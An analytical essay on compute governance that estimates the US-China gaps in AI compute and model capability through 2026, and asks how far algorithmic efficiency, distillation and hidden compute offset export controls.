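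How much defenders can gain from better AI depends on the field. In computer security, the owners of the best models can use them to find and fix flaws before weaker models find them. Pilz and colleagues add that large developers keep an advantage even when their models are no longer better, because they can run many more copies.

Biology is less favourable to defenders, because a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse one. Defenders can instead work on the steps that follow the design, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders or by restricting laboratory equipment. These measures make the design harder to use, but don't change how much compute it takes.

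### Buying time for defence

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define the "critical period" as the interval between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to many others. Others call it an adaptation buffer. Heim and Pilz expect it to be short, and think governments may sometimes be right to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

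If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, chips that resist tampering delay an actor with a tenth of the compute it needs by about two years. An actor with a ten-thousandth would have to wait 8.4 years at that rate, or 4.4 years if efficiency rose eightfold annually. Controls are likely to give more warning of a terrorist group training its own model than of a well-funded state doing so, because the group would probably have less compute.

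During the critical period, the leading developers can test their models for the dangerous ability and tell governments what they find. Governments can then pay to fix vulnerable software, introduce screening of DNA orders, or prepare tighter controls on compute if no defence seems possible. Because the warning comes from the leading developers' models, the plan depends on overseeing those developers closely as well as keeping chips from others.

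The time may go unused. Pilz and colleagues point out that companies may not build defensive tools unless governments commission them, and that automated defences may need legal permission to act inside sensitive networks. Developers can also overlook a dangerous ability until the model is in wide use. If they take six months to notice it, a critical period of 2.1 years leaves 1.6 years to respond, and one of 1.1 years leaves about seven months.

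The EU's compute threshold is a modest example of how slowly governments can react. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, but by April 2026 it still hadn't committed to one, although experts and governments had urged it to (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). At the historical rate, the compute needed for a given ability would nearly halve in those seven months. Delaying harm is worth something even if governments don't use the time, but people are then no better protected when the harm comes.

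Even a government that used the time well might not have enough of it. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that can meter their own computation would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If efficiency tripled annually over those five and a half to eight years, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take between 2.4 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²² FLOP by then. The chips would come too late to restrict most of today's dangerous capabilities. Their designers would have to target capabilities that take far more compute than anyone can now assemble.

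## Compute gaps and capability gaps since 2023

American AI companies have had several times as much compute as Chinese ones since 2023, yet the best Chinese models have usually been only about seven months behind. This is the main large-scale evidence that efficiency can make up for missing chips. How strong it is depends on what the two gaps measure, and on how far behind Chinese companies would be if they used their compute only as efficiently as American ones do.

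### The compute gap

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so the United States has received about seven times as much. These shares count chips by location and include those that China makes itself. An H100 in Malaysia counts as Malaysian, even if a Chinese company rents it.

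Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. It puts this gap at about 6. In December 2026 it published scenarios for where the gap could go:

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
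| Enforce the limits on renting and smuggling, and stop H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely settle between the two policies. For now, Chinese chip production looks more likely to grow slowly than quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

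Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, who write for the newsletter Exponential View, estimate that the American AI industry had three times as much usable compute as the Chinese one in 2023 and almost eight times as much by early 2026. These figures come from *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of their May 2026 article.

The gap between individual companies can be wider than the gap between countries. Azhar and Petrovic point out that five companies control most of the training compute in the United States, while China's smaller total is split among many. Anthropic, for example, has a tenfold lead over MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable figure for comparing leading laboratories, and sixfold to eightfold for comparing countries.

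Chinese companies also have less money, so export controls are not the only cause of the compute gap. Azhar and Petrovic report that Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285 billion for American ones. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

### The capability gap

The most useful measure of the capability gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that, from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model to set a record on the index was American and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

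Newer scores make it possible to extend the comparison. For a given Chinese model, one can look up the last American record below its score and the first one above it. The time since those two releases gives a range for the lag. The table applies this to scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| Chinese model | Released | Score | American records just below and above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
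| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The scores are uncertain, and Kimi K3's could plausibly be about 2.5 points higher or lower. The American record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the true lag could be about two months longer or shorter.

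DeepSeek, the usual example of efficiency, was further behind with V4-Pro than with R1. A better Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had scored 151.0 four days earlier in the same month.

Other testers get different lags for the same models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. Azhar and Petrovic cite estimates of eight months from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and three to six months from DeepSeek itself.

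Since then the American record has risen sharply. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3 is 17 points below Fable 5.2, which is about 14 months of progress at the average rate. But American models had passed Kimi K3's score only eight months before Fable 5.2 came out. The lag is therefore shorter when measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's level than by how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

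EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released after Kimi K3, matched an American model within 93 days on one index but was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another.

### How the choice of tests changes the lag

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ahead of American models on one test and far behind some of them on another. When Moonshot released it, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had just come first in a test of front-end coding, in which people compare web pages built by different models, with a score of 1,679 to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored only about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder.

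An index that averages many tests can have the same problem. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch index, but by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which are among Kimi K3's strengths. The Epoch index accounts for each test's difficulty, so doing well on an easy test adds little to a model's score. The Artificial Analysis index may still be the better guide for a company that wants help with everyday programming.

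Developers can also improve their scores by training for popular tests. They can do this without cheating, by collecting more practice problems like the ones in those tests. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, of which 24 covered images or agent tasks and none covered serious mathematics research, long texts or dangerous abilities. If Chinese companies tune their models to public tests more than American ones do, the measured lag is shorter than the real one.

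### Models that companies have not released

American companies sometimes use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch index at 161, well above Kimi K3's.

Dating Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic's staff got it lengthens Kimi K3's lag only slightly. GPT-5.4 Pro passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, and Mythos Preview had passed it nine days earlier, so the lower end of the lag rises from 4.4 to 4.7 months. Anthropic and OpenAI may have finished other models long before releasing them, which would lengthen the lag further.

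Unreleased models matter more when the lag is measured by how long the follower needs to catch up. Extrapolating the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. That is about twice the lag measured the other way.

Safety testing also affects the comparison, because a follower that releases its models sooner looks closer than it is. This could add about a month, according to scaling01, who thinks American companies test more thoroughly.

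### The estimate of a 4-to-7-fold advantage

Azhar and Petrovic conclude that Chinese laboratories get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as simple scaling would predict. They visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations, but the estimate depends mainly on a comparison of compute with results:

1. At the end of 2025, Chinese laboratories had about as much compute as American ones had two years earlier.
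2. If half of it served users, the amount left for training was about what American laboratories had in mid-2023.
3. With the same methods, Chinese models should therefore have been at least two years behind.
4. They were in fact only six to eight months behind.

On these figures, Chinese laboratories at the end of 2025 matched the compute American laboratories had in mid-2023, but the capability American laboratories had in about mid-2025. A factor of 4 to 7 would follow if American training compute grew by a factor of 2 to 2.6 a year over those two years.

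On this reading, the factor compares Chinese models with American models that are six to eight months older. Everyone's algorithms improve in that time, and at the historical rate of 2.8 times a year, seven months of shared progress accounts for a factor of 1.8. Dividing the original factor by 1.8 leaves Chinese companies with an advantage of 2.2 to 3.8 times over American companies at the same date.

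The estimated advantage also depends on the share of Chinese compute used to serve users. If that share was only a quarter, the laboratories had 1.5 times as much compute for training as Azhar and Petrovic assume, and the advantage falls to between 1.5 and 2.6.

The article's own reporting also counts against the idea that efficiency removes the need for chips. According to Huxiu's translation, Chinese laboratories told the visitors in every meeting that they did not have enough compute. They said the shortage meant fewer experiments and smaller models.

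### How much of the gap is left to explain

A calculation with fewer assumptions gives a similar answer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A lag of seven months then means that the leader has

12^(7/12) ≈ 4.3

times the follower's effective compute. If the leader has ten times as much physical compute, the follower must be getting 10 ÷ 4.3, or about 2.3 times, as much out of each unit.

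| Lag | Gap in effective compute | Left to explain if the compute gap is 7 | Left to explain if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 months | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 7 months | 4.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 14 months | 18 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A number below 1 means the Chinese companies got less out of their compute than the American ones. The longest lag Epoch AI found would imply this, and the shortest would imply that the Chinese companies got much more.

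The growth rate is also uncertain. With a seven-month lag and a tenfold compute gap, a factor of 3.5 would remain to be explained if effective compute grew sixfold a year, and a factor of 1.4 if it grew 30-fold.

A factor of about 2 remains after accounting for shared progress, so it must come from something that helps Chinese companies more than American ones, or from an error in estimating one of the two gaps.

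Better algorithms could account for the difference between the compute gap and the capability gap. Huxiu reports that several Chinese laboratories adopt only changes that raise efficiency by at least 20%. Five independent changes of 20% each would together raise efficiency by a factor of about 2.5. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024, and Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group adopted it after DeepSeek published it. But American companies could adopt it too.

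Epoch AI guesses that distillation is worth several times more compute. If so, distillation alone could account for the whole factor. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1.

**Hidden compute** would make the measured gap too wide. If an estimate of a tenfold gap missed a third of China's compute, about the share Epoch AI attributes to smuggling, the real gap would be 6.7, and only 1.6 would be left to explain. Trade records suggest such chips are easy to miss. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

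Tuning models to tests would make the measured lag too short, and so would unreleased American models. If the real lag were ten months instead of seven, the gap in effective compute would be 7.9, leaving only 1.3 to explain.

Any of these could account for almost all of the unexplained factor, but nobody has measured them well enough to determine how much each contributes. Astral Codex Ten argues that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence of a Chinese efficiency advantage.

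### Comparing single models

Comparing models with known estimates of training compute avoids some of these problems. Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model in July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b 11 days later. Epoch AI estimates that each took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The Qwen3 model scored 4 points higher on the capabilities index, equivalent to three to four months of progress. That suggests a modest Chinese advantage, though OpenAI kept gpt-oss small to make it cheap to run.

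Comparing other pairs of models gives very different results. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored within a point of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released four months earlier. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 120 times as much. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the gap probably reflects xAI's inefficiency more than Chinese efficiency.

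The change over time might be better evidence than any single comparison. If the compute gap grew from 3 to almost 8 while the lag stayed at about seven months, the unexplained part rose from 0.7 to 1.9. Chinese companies would then have gained on American ones in efficiency, or in distillation and hidden compute, as the chip controls tightened. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the compute gap has instead stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. If so, no special efficiency is needed to explain the trend.

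### The overseas compute rule of November 2026

The US rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. It is a partial test of whether better algorithms can replace lost compute.

Suppliers now need a licence to provide American AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s or 330 Blackwell B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). According to Rhodium Group, the rule also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

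At the speed DeepSeek achieved, training DeepSeek-V3 on 750 chips would take about five months, compared with less than two on its cluster of 2,048. Pre-training V4-Pro on 750 chips would take more than 14 months. A Chinese company could run several data centres that each stay under the limit, but it would then have to split a large training run between distant sites. Smaller experiments and the running of finished models are easier to divide between sites.

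Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would delay its next model, Kimi K4, until about mid-2027. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

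If compute sets the pace of Moonshot's work, a doubled interval implies losing about half of its compute. To avoid the delay, Moonshot would have to get about eight months ahead of the historical trend in efficiency. It apparently doesn't expect to manage that, despite its efficient methods.

### Chips and distillation in the reported delays

The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The company then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

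The rule can't explain why Z.ai missed its November target, because it took effect only on the 19th, and a model due that month should have been nearly finished by then. One of the unnamed sources blames the delay partly on American companies' measures against distillation, which have become more effective. If that is right, the delay so far shows that Z.ai depended on stronger models. The chip rule could cause a further delay into 2027, but that delay is still only a forecast.

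The two causes will be hard to separate at Moonshot as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have shut the company out, and it has reportedly started distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If Kimi K4 is late, the cause could be a lack of chips, a lack of good answers to train on, or ordinary technical problems.

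Companies that train only on chips inside China could provide a better comparison, because the rule doesn't reduce the compute they already have. If they slow down as much as companies that rent chips abroad, distillation is the more likely cause. If only the companies that rent abroad slow down, access to those chips probably mattered more.

All the reports about Moonshot and Z.ai rest on unnamed sources, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Rental prices give the reports some independent support. The Business Times reported that the cost of renting Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, and that data centres in Asia have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones. This suggests that the rule has reduced Chinese demand in the legal market, though the fall in price could have other causes.

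Z.ai has also produced the best recent evidence that efficiency can substitute for compute. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai will have made up for a larger chip shortage than the one Moonshot fears.

Reducing a model's total parameters does not necessarily reduce its compute, because only the active parameters add to the compute. Z.ai also built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, so its total compute should include the earlier training. The company has not abandoned its 3-trillion-parameter model, which suggests that it wants both a better design and more compute.

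In Rhodium's scenario, the compute gap doubles from 6-fold to 12-fold if Washington enforces the rule strictly. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, a doubling adds about three months to the lag. A 17-fold gap would add about five months. Chinese companies could prevent this only by becoming another 2 or 3 times more efficient through gains that American companies don't share.

### The compute needed to serve users

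RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many copies or sell them as cheaply as a larger rival. Export controls therefore limit a country's AI industry more than they limit any single model.

DeepSeek's efficient training methods helped it make R1, but it didn't have enough server capacity to meet demand. In February 2025, a few weeks after releasing the model, it temporarily stopped developers from buying more credit.

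Token counts indicate how much compute running AI models can take. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese models processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, compared with 4,000 trillion for the main Western suppliers. An editor's note in Huxiu cites a lower official Chinese figure for March of just over 140 trillion a day, or about 4,200 trillion a month.

Suppose that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 processed all the tokens in the official figure. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the total is

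2 × 37 billion × 4,200 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations a month,

or more than 90 times the compute for V3's pre-training. At the speed V3's chips achieved in training, that would keep about 350,000 of them busy. The real number could be lower, because many people use smaller models and companies can reuse some calculations. It could also be higher, since chips usually perform fewer useful operations per second when they write text than when they train.

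Gaps measured in operations probably understate the American advantage in serving users. Bogaart and colleagues note that newer chips can outperform older ones at running models by much more than their raw speed suggests. According to Azhar and Petrovic, a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation GB300 chips answers users 30 times as fast in real time as an equivalent group of H100s. American companies are ordering these racks in huge numbers, while Chinese companies can't legally import them without a licence.

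Efficient models let companies serve more people with the same chips, which helps explain China's low prices. In May 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged 28 times as much for Claude Opus 4.6. The price gap exaggerates the difference in efficiency because prices also include each company's profit. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored about 6 points higher on the Epoch index.

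Low prices have not given Chinese companies a large share of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chip shortages may be one reason, and Chinese customers may also be less willing to pay. But even companies with far more chips can't serve everyone who would pay. Microsoft and Anthropic have said that a lack of compute has cost them substantial revenue.
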